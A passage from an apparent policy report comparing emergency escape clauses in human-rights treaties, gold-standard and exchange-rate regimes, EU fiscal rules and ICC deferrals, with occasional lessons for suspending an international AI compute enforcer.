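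The researchers separately examined how long derogations lasted and found that the level of violence was the best predictor. Stable democracies and states with strong courts usually ended theirs quickly unless violence was severe. Five states with both features derogated for five or more consecutive years: Colombia, Israel, Türkiye, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. Some of these cases fit the theory fairly well. Colombia filed six short derogations and extensions between 1992 and 1995 after separate outbreaks of violence. Türkiye suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces in 1990. It lifted the restrictions in some of those provinces in 1991 and restored all but one of the rights in the rest in 1992.

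Voters are a weaker safeguard in the other cases, because they are less likely to punish a government for restricting the rights of people outside the majority. Britain's derogation after 2001 applied to foreigners, Israel's has mainly affected Palestinians, and Türkiye's covered mainly Kurdish provinces. Courts can still protect unpopular minorities, as the House of Lords did, but they do so without much public support.

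### Whether the protected core holds

A government that gives notice of a derogation may still torture people. *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) compared human-rights violations during notified emergencies with violations at other times, using a global sample from 1981 to 2008. If the protection of core rights works, violations of those rights should not increase during a derogation, even if violations of other rights do.

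| Type of government | Rights that a state may suspend | Rights in the protected core |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | More violations | More violations |
| Governments between autocracy and democracy | More violations of some rights | More violations of some rights |
| Democracies | No statistically significant change | No statistically significant change |

Neumayer concludes that the ICCPR fails to protect the core rights where they most need it. This seems right about the result, but it does not follow that giving notice of a derogation makes abuse worse. Governments give notice during a war or rebellion, which would probably increase torture in an autocracy anyway. Isolating the effect of notice would require comparing similar emergencies with and without it.

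Democracies have not always respected the protected core either. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, cites the British interrogation methods known as the "five techniques". An official inquiry found that British forces had used some or all of them in Malaya, Kenya, Cyprus, British Guiana, Aden and Northern Ireland, all places for which Britain had derogated. The European Commission of Human Rights later classified their use in Northern Ireland as torture and the Court called it inhuman treatment, both of which were banned under the protected core throughout.

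A protected core defines what a government may not do, but it does not stop soldiers and police from doing it. Interrogations take place in private, and an emergency often removes the lawyers and judges who might have checked on them. An AI enforcer's protected core could be more secure if it included functions that neither side could switch off alone, such as keeping records. Otherwise, its protection would depend on the good behaviour of the state that wanted the suspension.

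### The COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic let researchers compare different states' responses to the same emergency. Helfer (2021), in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*, notes that far more states adopted emergency measures than formally derogated. By early May 2020, 12 of the 24 parties to the American Convention had given notice of derogation, compared with 10 of the 47 parties to the European Convention and 14 of the 173 parties to the ICCPR.

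Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss (2024), in *Pandemic Pass?*, counted 92 derogations from the ICCPR by 23 states up to June 2021. Guatemala filed 18 and Peru 17. Where the notices gave a time limit, the average was 41 days. More than 100 countries declared emergencies over the same period. The Nordic countries, which are usually very active in human-rights law, filed no derogations.

States that stayed silent were not necessarily evading the rules. The ICCPR already allows governments to restrict movement and public meetings to protect health, so some could reasonably think they did not need to derogate. In a case about Romania's lockdown, the European Court found that the right to liberty did not apply to the complaint, so it did not have to consider the derogation. Domestic law also mattered. India's constitution allows a national emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion.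 Wallace reports one explanation that countries such as Latvia and Estonia found it easy to derogate because their laws provided for states of emergency, while Austria and Sweden had no clear procedure.

Comstock found that states were more likely to derogate when the World Health Organization (WHO) issued more statements about the pandemic and when global deaths rose, whereas domestic cases and deaths generally made no clear difference. These international factors may explain the timing of derogations better than they explain which states derogated, because every country received the same WHO statements. Still, they qualify the earlier finding that international influences hardly matter, at least for an emergency that affects everyone.

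*Pandemic Pass?* also found that, among 139 countries, those that gave notice of derogation imposed more restrictions on rights. In June 2021, for example, a typical derogating state had a 54 percent probability of restricting movement within the country, compared with 18 percent for a state that had not derogated. This is what one would expect if governments used derogations for their declared purpose.

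The clearest benefit was in time limits. States that derogated had an 86 to 89 percent probability of no problem with the time limits on their measures, compared with about 66 percent for other states. They were also 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory policies, but this result was uncertain and the difference had disappeared by June 2021. The study found no measurable difference in violations of the protected core. Its results do not support the claim in its abstract that states without derogations were more likely to violate these rights.

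The researchers also warn that derogations did little to prevent abusive enforcement. They suggest that the ministers who write the notices may care about treaty obligations while the police who enforce a curfew do not. They also suggest that giving notice may attract more scrutiny, leading observers to record more abuses in these states. In either case, a notice seems to influence what governments control by decree, such as the emergency's end date, more than how police enforce the rules.

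A companion paper by the same researchers, *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), found that the odds of derogating were nearly four times as high for governments that were weakening democratic checks as for others. Among these governments, those that derogated were much less likely to adopt discriminatory policies than those that did not, but slightly more likely to impose severe restrictions on the media.

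These results suggest that giving notice may restrain even governments with poor records, but there are two reasons for caution. The index that identifies backsliding states is based on violations during the pandemic, so it is not surprising that these states violated more rights. And all the backsliding states that derogated were in Central or South America, where governments had given notice more readily before the pandemic, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between regions.

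### Emergencies that last for years

Under the European Convention, the lack of a fixed time limit has caused more trouble than letting states derogate without giving up anything in return. Wallace examined all 45 derogations up to 2020 and found that they lasted 1,437 days on average, or about four years. The longest, Britain's first derogation for Northern Ireland, lasted 11,025 days, or more than 30 years. A few cases this long can make the average misleading, but even four years is a long time for an exceptional measure.

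Wallace blames the European Court for much of this. The UN Human Rights Committee says that emergency measures must be exceptional and temporary. The Court, however, said in *A and Others* that it had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. In 2001 it had rejected a complaint about detention in Northern Ireland under a derogation more than ten years old. Governments have also described threats without indicating when they might end. Britain called the terrorist threat "a continuing one" in 2001, and France called it "of a lasting nature" in 2015.

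The Court's position is defensible. Terrorist campaigns and civil wars can last for decades, and a fixed deadline would force a government either to give up measures it still needed or to invent a new emergency. The Court prefers to make its test stricter as the danger declines. In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), it said that the reasons for a derogation gradually lose force as an emergency becomes less intense. But this helps only if somebody brings a case, and that person may already have spent years in detention.

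Emergency measures may continue after a derogation ends. Wallace argues that governments often move emergency powers into ordinary law and then no longer need to give notice. France also used powers created after terrorist attacks to impose home curfews on people it suspected of planning violence at a climate summit, which led to one of the 2024 cases on the Court's list.

Short time limits do not keep emergency powers temporary if renewal is easy. El Salvador declared a state of exception in March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in a single weekend. Each declaration lasts 30 days, but by the end of 2025 the legislature had renewed it more than forty times and police had arrested more than 80,000 people. Neither courts nor voters were likely to stop the renewals, because the governing party had replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber in 2021 and the crackdown was so popular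 that President Nayib Bukele easily won re-election in 2024. A short deadline on suspending an AI enforcer would be just as ineffective if states could renew the suspension as easily.

Ukraine has used its derogation more carefully, in circumstances at least as serious. It first derogated in 2015 because of the fighting in the east, and derogated much more broadly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In 2024 it withdrew part of the derogation, although the war and martial law continued. The clause allowed Ukraine to restore some of its obligations before the emergency ended, an option it did not have under the landmine treaty.

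Wallace concludes that states derogate when they should not and also fail to derogate when they should. No party to the European Convention has ever derogated for a military operation outside its own territory. The Court ruled in 2014 that Britain could detain prisoners of war and dangerous civilians in Iraq without having derogated, because it interpreted the right to liberty in line with the laws of war. This was a practical solution, but it gives governments less reason to declare such suspensions openly.

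### What restrains governments, and how to strengthen it

Supporters of derogation clauses claim that abuse is restrained by requiring governments to give notice and by protecting a core of rights that cannot be suspended. The evidence for notice is moderately good. Governments that give it tend to set time limits and keep to them, and their citizens can check what they promised. The evidence for the protected core is much weaker. Violations of core rights rise in autocracies during notified emergencies, and giving notice made no measurable difference to these rights during the pandemic.

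Domestic courts and voters probably explain more of the restraint than international review does. Democracies with strong courts derogate most often, give the most information and do not seem to increase abuses during derogations. International reviewers are slow and usually accept the government's claim of an emergency. Their review matters most when it supports national judges, as it did in the British case and that of the Turkish journalists. The pandemic results complicate this somewhat, because many of the states that derogated lacked strong democratic institutions.

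Helfer accepts that the present system has serious problems and proposes reforms in five areas: embeddedness, engagement, information, timing and scope. Embeddedness means tying derogation more closely to domestic law, and Helfer cites a law in the Dominican Republic that requires the government to derogate when it declares a state of emergency, but says such laws are rare. To improve engagement, international bodies could respond to a derogation when it begins instead of waiting for a complaint. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights already issues urgent precautionary measures, and the UN Human Rights Committee has occasionally demanded urgent reports from governments. Helfer suggests both could use these procedures to review derogations.

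Unlike the other two treaties, the American Convention already requires governments to announce when a suspension will end. Wallace proposes going further with a new protocol to the European Convention, under which emergency measures would expire unless renewed and states would have to set up domestic procedures to review those measures. The protocol would also improve the rules on notice and make it easier to derogate for operations abroad.

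These reforms address the right weaknesses, but governments must be willing to adopt them. A government that has already replaced its judges could easily satisfy a domestic review requirement. Early international engagement seems more promising because it does not depend on the state's own institutions, but it would work only if the international body were willing to question whether there was an emergency.

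An AI agreement could borrow the rules on notice fairly easily, but it could not rely on the same domestic pressure. Derogations mainly harm people inside the country that declares them, and some of those people can vote or sue. Suspending an AI enforcer would mainly endanger other states, whose citizens cannot vote in the suspending country and often cannot sue there. Voters in the suspending country might even welcome a suspension that gave it an advantage. The other parties would therefore need the power to challenge a suspension.

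## Currency regimes, from gold to the euro's fiscal rules

Investors also judge whether a government's emergency is real, and they can act long before a court or another state does. A government that fixes its exchange rate promises to exchange its currency for gold or another currency at a stated price. If investors think it is about to suspend or change that promise, they can sell the currency the same day. Their reactions have differed considerably under the gold standard, the Bretton Woods system that followed the Second World War, and Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism. The euro replaced many of these exchange-rate promises with limits on government budgets, which have their own escape clauses.

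### The gold standard as a rule with an exception

Under a gold standard, a government fixes the price of gold in its own currency and buys and sells gold at that price without limit. The United States defined the dollar in 1792 as 24.75 grains of gold, or $19.39 an ounce. Britain kept the price at about £3.85 an ounce from 1717 to 1931, apart from two long interruptions. Where paper money circulated, the important promise was convertibility, meaning anyone could exchange a banknote for gold at the fixed price.

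Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that this promise allowed a government to suspend convertibility during a war if it restored the old price afterwards. They call this a contingent rule. The country may be off gold during the war and for an adjustment period afterwards, which is the same length after every war. A government that is off gold at any other time is breaking the rule.

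The exception helped governments pay for wars. A government at war usually has to borrow, and it gets better terms if lenders trust it to repay in money that has kept its value. Once it has borrowed, however, it is tempted to let inflation shrink the debt rather than raise taxes, and lenders know this. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a bond that repays £100 in a year sells for about £95. If lenders expect inflation to reduce the value of that £100 by a fifth, they will pay only about £76. Bordo and Kydland cite a model by Edward Prescott in which a government that cannot bind itself always defaults, so nobody lends to it and it has to pay for everything out of current taxes.

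A promise to return to gold at the old price eased this problem. The government could print money while the war lasted, and lenders could still expect repayment at the old value.

Bordo and Kydland think a practical rule should perhaps include only the most important exceptions, though an ideal one would have many for different circumstances. They argue that a long list makes the rule harder to understand and leads the public to doubt that the government will keep it. Governments relied mainly on their reputation to make their commitment to the rule believable. Sweden also required two identical parliamentary votes, with an election between them, to change its laws on gold.

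### Britain from 1797 to 1821

On 26 February 1797 the British government released the Bank of England from its duty to exchange notes for gold. Britain was at war with France and feared an invasion, and a run on banks outside London had drained the Bank's reserves. The suspension lasted 24 years, though people had expected it to last for months.

As the war continued, the Bank helped finance military spending and the pound fell against foreign currencies. The Bullion Report of 1810 blamed the fall on the Bank's issue of notes and recommended a return to gold at the old price within two years. The government opposed a return in wartime. But over the following decade there was little discussion of abandoning gold altogether or of returning with a cheaper pound.

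The wars ended in 1815, but the Bank obtained further postponements by arguing that exchange rates were unfavourable. In July 1819 Parliament set a timetable for returning to gold by 1823, and the Bank completed the return early, in 1821. The return required prices to fall, which hurt farmers and Birmingham's manufacturers, who pressed unsuccessfully for a cheaper pound.

Bordo and Kydland regard the postponements after 1815 as breaches of the rule because the emergency had ended. Each postponement also gave the public a reason to doubt that the government would ever return to gold. Nobody had fixed the length of the adjustment period in advance, so there was no date on which the government was clearly late.

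Even so, the promise seems to have restrained the government during the suspension. Bordo and Eugene White found that Britain did not use money printing the way a government with no plan to return to gold would have.

In practice, Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1914, and it returned at the old price in 1925. Bordo and Kydland suggest that its successful return to gold in 1821 may have helped it pay for even more of the First World War with debt and new money. But the 1925 return required a painful fall in prices, and Britain left gold for good in 1931. Keeping a promise to return to exactly the old terms can be very damaging if circumstances have changed.

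### The United States from 1862 to 1879

The American suspension was less orderly. The federal government planned to pay for the Civil War with taxes and loans, but within a year it resorted to paper notes, known as greenbacks. It presumed that holders would eventually be able to exchange them for gold, but it set no date or terms.

After the Civil War ended in 1865, advocates and opponents fought for a decade over a quick return to gold. Congress began to withdraw greenbacks in 1866 and stopped in 1868, after falling prices caused a public outcry. In 1869 it guaranteed bondholders payment in gold. The government put $26 million of retired greenbacks back into circulation in 1873. In 1875 a departing Republican Congress set the return for 1 January 1879. The 1876 presidential election put this in some doubt, but Rutherford Hayes, who favoured gold, won by one electoral vote. The government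 resumed gold payments on schedule at the prewar price of $20.67 an ounce.

The bond market suggests that investors believed in the return despite these reversals. They accepted less interest on bonds payable in greenbacks than on bonds payable in gold, which makes sense if they expected the greenback to rise. Charles Calomiris compared the rise investors expected in each half-year from 1869 to 1878 with the actual change, and found differences close to zero in most periods. The two main exceptions were the first half of 1869, when Congress guaranteed payment in gold, and the first half of 1876, before the election. However, these figures begin four years after the war, so they offer little evidence of what investors believed during it.

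### The letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866

A second exception dealt with banking panics. Under the Bank Charter Act of 1844, the Bank of England could issue £14 million of notes without gold behind them, and any further notes needed backing from its reserves. The limit protected convertibility, but the Bank could run out of notes to lend just when everybody wanted them. The Act contained no escape clause, but Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister who introduced it, expected ministers to take responsibility for breaking the limit if they had to.

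On 25 October 1847 the prime minister and the chancellor of the exchequer wrote to the Bank of England, advising it to lend more freely. They said that if this took the Bank over the legal limit on its notes, they would ask Parliament to protect it from legal consequences. In return, the Bank had to charge at least 8 percent interest, give any extra profit to the public, and bring its notes back within the limit as soon as possible. Notes remained convertible into gold throughout. Ministers wrote similar letters in two later panics.

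| Date of letter | Minimum interest rate | Did the Bank exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1847 | 8 percent | No |
| 12 November 1857 | 10 percent | Yes, for a few weeks |
| 11 May 1866 | 10 percent | No |

The letters relieved the pressure each time. In 1847 and 1866 the announcement was enough on its own. Merchants and bankers had been hoarding notes because they feared none would be left, and they had no reason to continue once they knew the Bank could issue more. The high interest rate discouraged borrowers who simply wanted cheap money. Although no law provided for these letters, they set a price, a protected core and a duty to return more clearly than many treaty clauses do. It helped that the government was dealing with one bank and did not need other states' consent.

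*The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* counts 38 suspensions, 24 of which ended with a return to gold without a devaluation. In the other 14, holders of the currency did not get the old price back.

### Bretton Woods and the undefined trigger

The governments that met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944 wanted stable exchange rates without the falling prices and unemployment that returning to gold had caused. Each member of the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) declared a par value for its currency, a fixed price in gold or US dollars, and kept the market rate within 1 percent of it. A member could change its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium".

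Under the gold standard, a country that suspended gold payments was supposed to return to the old price, whereas a country that devalued under Bretton Woods adopted a new price permanently. The Bretton Woods exception was therefore closer to an agreed amendment than to a suspension.

The IMF's founding agreement did not define "fundamental disequilibrium". Governments generally took it to mean a gap in a country's international payments that was too large and lasting to close without high unemployment or trade restrictions. A precise definition would have made the Fund's decisions more predictable, but speculators would also have known which figures to watch.

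The Fund could not object to a change in par value if that change, added to all earlier ones, came to no more than 10 percent of the original par value. A larger change required the Fund's agreement, which it had to give if it was satisfied that the change was necessary to correct a fundamental disequilibrium. It could not refuse because of a country's social or political policies. A member that went ahead despite an objection could lose access to the Fund's loans. France introduced a system of several exchange rates against the Fund's wishes in 1948 and could not borrow again until 1954.

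In practice, the Fund had little opportunity to examine a large devaluation, which largely defeated the purpose of requiring an outside body's approval. A government had to keep its plans secret, because anyone who learned of them would sell the currency first. In September 1949 Britain formally sought approval to cut the pound from $4.03 to $2.80 on the same weekend it announced the change. The chancellor, Sir Stafford Cripps, had repeatedly denied that he would devalue.

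Governments also waited too long. Harold Wilson's government took office in October 1964 with a large payments deficit and spent three years defending the pound with foreign loans, spending cuts and a temporary charge on imports. It devalued the pound to $2.40 in November 1967. Devaluation looked like an admission of failure, so ministers had a political reason to put it off. The trigger gave them another reason, because a problem had to last for some time before anybody could call it fundamental.

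By then speculators could see the problem too, and selling pounds was what traders call a one-way bet. They would make a large profit if the government devalued and lose little if it did not, since there was almost no chance that the pound would rise.

In August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would temporarily stop exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold. It never resumed, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating. Nixon had set no date for resuming the exchange and made no believable promise to restore the old price.

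### Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism

The Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) began in March 1979 as part of the European Monetary System. Most participating governments kept their currencies within 2.25 percent of agreed central rates against one another, while Italy had a wider band of 6 percent. A government could change its central rate only if all the participants agreed. Finance ministers and central bankers negotiated these realignments, usually over a weekend.

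Negotiation let governments share the political embarrassment. In March 1983, for example, Germany raised the value of the mark by 5.5 percent, while France lowered the franc by 2.5 percent and adopted an austerity programme. Participants had agreed on eleven realignments by January 1987, most of them fairly small, and so avoided the long delays of Bretton Woods.

But France and Italy also relied on capital controls, which limited how much money people could move abroad before a realignment. Obstfeld (1988), in *Competitiveness, Realignment, and Speculation*, warned that their plans to remove these controls put the policy of periodic realignment in doubt.

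The danger depended partly on how large a devaluation investors expected. If they expected it to restore all the competitiveness that exporters had lost to inflation, they had good reason to sell the currency in advance, and their selling could start a spiral of rising prices and further devaluations. If they expected it to restore only some of that competitiveness, the spiral could not start. An escape clause that gives only partial relief may therefore be more stable than one that gives full relief.

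After January 1987 governments largely stopped realigning their currencies and began to treat fixed rates as a step towards a single currency. France and Italy removed their remaining capital controls by 1990. That year Germany reunified, and its central bank, the Bundesbank, raised interest rates to contain the resulting inflation. Other members had to keep their rates high to hold their currencies against the mark, even as their economies weakened. In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the path to the single currency, and investors began to doubt that governments would continue to keep interest rates high despite their weak economies.

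Italy devalued by 7 percent on 13 September 1992. Three days later Britain raised its main interest rate from 10 to 12 percent, announced a further rise to 15 percent, and left the mechanism that evening. Italy left the next day. Spain, Portugal and Ireland devalued within a few months. After investors attacked the French franc in the summer of 1993, governments widened most of the bands to 15 percent on either side, which left little of the original commitment.

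The Bundesbank had a private escape clause. ERM rules required central banks to support a weak currency without limit once it reached the edge of its band. But in 1978 the Bundesbank had obtained the German government's assurance that it could stop if this support threatened price stability in Germany, so the countries that most needed the support could not fully rely on it.

### Obstfeld's self-fulfilling escape

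A central bank can usually defend an exchange rate if it is willing to raise interest rates high enough. The government has to decide whether the defence is worth the damage to its economy. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, argues that most earlier theories explain little about the ERM's collapse because they ignore how governments respond to markets. In Obstfeld's models, an arbitrary change in investors' expectations can make a fairly credible exchange rate fragile.

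Obstfeld developed this argument in *Destabilizing effects of exchange-rate escape clauses* (1996; journal version 1997). A government promises to keep its exchange rate fixed except after a severe shock, and it suffers politically if it devalues. Investors who expect a devaluation demand higher interest to hold the currency. Higher interest rates make the fixed exchange rate more painful to keep, so the government fulfills the investors' expectation by devaluing after a moderate shock that it would otherwise have endured.

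The effect on interest rates can be enormous. If investors expect a 10 percent devaluation within a week, they need about 10 percent interest for that week, or 520 percent a year, to keep holding the currency. Sweden, which had tied its currency to those of the European Community without joining the ERM, raised a central-bank lending rate to 500 percent in September 1992 but abandoned the peg in November.

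An example with invented numbers shows how the same clause can lead to two different outcomes. Each quarter, a country's economy is good with probability 0.5, weak with probability 0.4 or bad with probability 0.1. The government's loss from keeping the exchange rate fixed is 0 in a good quarter, 9 in a weak one and 30 in a bad one. Its loss from devaluing is always 12, and devaluing lowers the currency's value by 10 percent.

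Investors set interest rates before they know what sort of quarter it will be. If they see a 10 percent chance of a devaluation, they demand an extra 1 percent for the quarter, and if they see a 50 percent chance, an extra 5 percent. Each extra percentage point adds 1 to the cost of keeping the exchange rate fixed.

| State of the economy | Cost of keeping the rate if investors see a 10 percent chance of devaluation | Cost of keeping the rate if they see a 50 percent chance | Cost of devaluing |
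|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Weak | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Bad | 31 | 35 | 12 |

If investors see a 10 percent chance of devaluation, the government devalues only in bad quarters, which make up 10 percent of the total, so the investors are right. If they see a 50 percent chance, it devalues in both weak and bad quarters, which make up 50 percent of the total, so they are right again. The economy and the clause are the same in both cases. The tipping point is a 30 percent chance, at which the cost of keeping the rate in a weak quarter reaches 12. A rumour that pushes expectations above that level can move the country from the calm outcome to the crisis.

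The government's average loss is 5.7 a quarter in the calm outcome and 8.5 in the crisis outcome. If the government could make devaluation impossible, investors would demand no extra interest and the average loss would be 6.6. The clause is therefore better than a permanently fixed rate if investors stay calm and worse if they do not. Obstfeld similarly concludes that penalizing politicians for realignments may improve matters but can also produce results far worse than an irrevocably fixed rate.

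A higher penalty for devaluing can rule out the crisis outcome. If the penalty were 15 instead of 12, the government would keep the rate in a weak quarter even if investors saw a 50 percent chance of devaluation, because keeping it would mean a loss of only 14. Investors would then have no reason to expect more than the 10 percent chance of devaluation that comes from bad quarters. The average loss would be 6.0, which is still better than having no clause. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the penalty only has to discourage governments from using the clause over minor problems, but here it must also exceed the loss from keeping the rate during a panic. Obstfeld doubts that governments can easily design such a rule in practice, because their promises have limited credibility.

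Economists disagree about whether the crises of 1992 and 1993 were self-fulfilling. Krugman (1996) is sceptical in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*. He argues that if everyone can see a country's position getting worse, investors will attack as soon as an attack can succeed, so there is only one possible outcome and a change of mood isn't needed to explain it. Britain in 1992 fits this view fairly well, since it was in recession and could not lower its interest rates far without leaving the mechanism. France in 1993 fits it less well, because French inflation was lower than German inflation and the franc returned close to its old rate within months of the bands being widened. But French unemployment was high, so investors had some reason to wonder how long the government would keep defending the franc.

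### Why expectations did less harm under gold

The prospect of a suspension could cause a run under the gold standard too, as it did in Britain in 1797, when people wanted gold before the banks ran out. But a credible promise to return to the old rate gave investors a reason to support the currency during the suspension. Investors who held greenbacks in the 1870s expected to exchange them for gold at the old price, so greenbacks became more attractive to buy when their value fell. Those who held lire through the devaluation of 1992 could not expect the government to restore the old rate.

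The trigger was also easier to recognise. Everyone could see a war, and few people would suspect a government of starting one just to stop paying out gold, so investors could distinguish a justified suspension from an excuse. A fundamental disequilibrium, by contrast, was partly the result of the government's own policies, and outsiders could not tell exactly when one existed.

Before 1914, governments could also promise to return to the old gold price with less fear of losing office, because many of the workers who suffered most when prices and wages fell could not vote. A modern government would find the same promise harder to keep.

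The expectation of an escape can be useful if it calms people, which it does when the escape would remove what they fear. It alarms them when the escape would bring about what they fear. Merchants in 1847 wanted banknotes, and the suspension supplied them, so news of it ended the panic. Investors in 1992 feared a devaluation, which was the escape available to governments.

An AI enforcer would probably face the more dangerous version of this problem. Two states that expected a suspension soon might each stockpile chips and prepare a large training run to start as soon as enforcement stopped. Each would then have more to gain from a suspension and be more willing to request one. A rule similar to the return to the old gold price might help. For example, any computing power a state used above the cap during a suspension could count against its later allowance. This would remove much of the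 incentive to prepare, if someone could still measure the use and the state had not already gained an irreversible lead.

### The euro's general escape clause

Countries that share the euro cannot devalue against one another, so the rules limit their government budgets instead. The EU's Stability and Growth Pact aims to keep each government's annual deficit below 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and its debt below 60 percent, or falling towards that level. Since a 2024 reform, each government has also had to follow an agreed multi-year spending path. The pact applies to all EU members, but the EU can fine only those in the euro area.

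The pact has two escape clauses. Under both, the European Commission (the EU's executive) makes a recommendation and the Council of national ministers decides.

| Part | General escape clause | National escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU | Exceptional circumstances outside a state's control, with a major impact on its public finances |
| Who judges it | The Council, on the Commission's recommendation | The Council, on the Commission's recommendation, after the state asks |
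| Price | None | None |
| Protected core | Public finances must stay sustainable over the medium term | The same |
| Time limit | One year at a time under the 2024 rules | The Council sets a limit; four years for defence |
| Return to normal | The agreed limits apply again when the period ends | The same |

EU governments used the general clause for the first time in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The cause was visible and plainly outside their control. Investors did not punish them, partly because the European Central Bank was buying large amounts of government bonds, which held down borrowing costs.

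Ending the suspension was harder. In March 2021 the Commission said its main test would be whether the economy had returned to its pre-pandemic size. The EU economy reached that point by the end of 2021, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices then provided new reasons for delay. The clause stayed in force until the end of 2023, a year longer than the Commission had planned. The limits then returned in a revised form, and in July 2024 the Council opened disciplinary procedures over excessive deficits against seven states, including France and Italy.

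### The national clause for defence

In March 2025 EU leaders welcomed a plan to use the national clause for defence, in response to Russia's war and growing doubts about American protection. The Council activated it for 15 states on 8 July 2025. According to The Sofia Globe's *EU ministers activate flexibility in EU fiscal rules for Bulgaria*, the flexibility lasts four years and allows extra spending of up to 1.5 percent of GDP. Germany followed that autumn. Austria became the 17th user in February 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and Spain became the 18th in June. The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats* notes that Spain must still follow the usual rules for its other spending.

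On 9 November 2026, Italy became the 19th of the EU's 27 members to use the clause. An exception that more than two-thirds of the members use at once, and for years, is no longer very exceptional. The reason for using it is real, but the clause is now partly a substitute for changing the rules for everyone.

Italy's case also shows how an escape clause's trigger can widen. In May 2026 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni asked the Commission for more room to protect households and businesses from an energy shock caused by war in the Middle East. The EU then extended the defence clause to certain energy measures. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reports that these measures can reach 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total over 2026 to 2028, normally within the existing ceiling of 1.5 percent.

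Italy had to activate the clause for defence before it could get this flexibility for energy, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries*. States that have already reached the ceiling may exceed it if their finances remain sustainable.

Di Capua (2026), in *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*, reports that Italy plans to use up to 0.3 percent of GDP for defence and up to another 0.3 percent for energy in each of 2027 and 2028. The energy money will go mainly to renewable power and storage, more efficient public buildings, and transport. These are sensible investments, but they are only distantly related to the security emergency for which the EU first activated the flexibility clause. Italy will report every six months, and the Commission will check afterwards what it spent on each measure.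 These checks can show whether the money went where the government said it would, but not whether the emergency justified the spending.

### What the fiscal watchdogs say about returning

The European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, accepted the defence clause in 2025 on condition that governments use the flexibility only for defence and explain how they would eventually pay for the higher spending. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, warned that the clause should not become "a backdoor for broader fiscal loosening".

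The Board has become more critical since then. In March 2026 it drew attention to the "extensive interpretation" of the clause and urged governments to plan for permanently higher defence spending before the clause expires (European Fiscal Board, 2026). In June it said that energy measures did not justify looser budgets and that governments should keep to their agreed spending paths. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility* reports that Hasekamp found the geopolitical case for the energy extension less obvious than the case for defence.

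National watchdogs have similar worries. The Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) reports that the new rules are already under strain. It finds that the clause has accommodated most of the defence spending, but that the effects of this spending increasingly show up in places the clause does not cover.

The main difficulty is that the spending will outlast the emergency. A government that suspended gold payments could expect most of its war spending to stop when the war did. European governments mean to keep their armies larger, so when the clause expires they will have to raise taxes, cut other spending or obtain another exception. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects them to face this choice in 2029 and regards social protection, which makes up about 40 percent of government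 spending in the EU, as the area most exposed to cuts.

Some governments are struggling to comply even while the clause is still available. In November 2026 the Commission assessed the 2027 draft budgets of 17 euro-area countries and found eight compliant, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). Italy and Estonia were among the eight. Germany and Finland, which also use the clause, were at risk of non-compliance.

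## Cases in which the enforcer itself was suspended

Governments have occasionally stopped an international enforcer while the obligations it enforced continued. The UN Security Council can pause the work of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and the United States has kept the WTO's Appellate Body from hearing cases since December 2019. Enforcement can also restart automatically, as UN sanctions on Iran did in September 2025 after a gap of nearly ten years.

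The outcome in each case depended heavily on the default, which is what happens if governments cannot agree on what to do next.

### Pausing the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Under Article 16 of its founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, the Court may not begin or continue an investigation or prosecution for 12 months after the UN Security Council asks it not to. The Council can renew the request, but must act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. The request therefore depends on a threat to peace, not on a fault in the Court.

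A request to pause the Court's work, and each renewal of it, needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. If a pause is not renewed, the Court may resume work without anyone's permission. Human Rights Watch (2002) pointed out that any seven members, or a single permanent member, can therefore end a pause by blocking its renewal.

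The article has two awkward features. China, Russia and the United States can vote to pause the Court even though they have never joined it. The article also does not provide for preserving evidence, so a long pause could ruin a case that later resumed.

The Council first used Article 16 in July 2002, within two weeks of the Rome Statute's entry into force. The United States had threatened to veto UN peacekeeping missions if its soldiers risked prosecution. Resolution 1422 asked the Court not to proceed for a year against peacekeepers from states that had not joined the Statute, although no such case existed. ASIL's *U.S. Drops Plan to Exempt G.I.'s from U.N. Court* expresses doubt that the article allows a blanket request made before anyone has contemplated an investigation. The United States had wanted a permanent exemption, but the resolution stated only an intention to renew the request.

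In June 2003 the Council renewed the exemption by twelve votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. It again declared that it intended to continue doing so for as long as necessary. Secretary-General Kofi Annan warned that adopting the exemption every year could undermine both the Court and the Council (United Nations, 2003).

The United States proposed a second renewal in May 2004 but put off the vote while the Council worked on a resolution about Iraq. A diplomat told Fox News that the proposal would probably have received the nine votes it needed if the Council had voted immediately. Over the next five weeks, the scandal over American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib grew, and Annan spoke out against the exemption. The United States dropped the proposal on 23 June, a week before the exemption expired.

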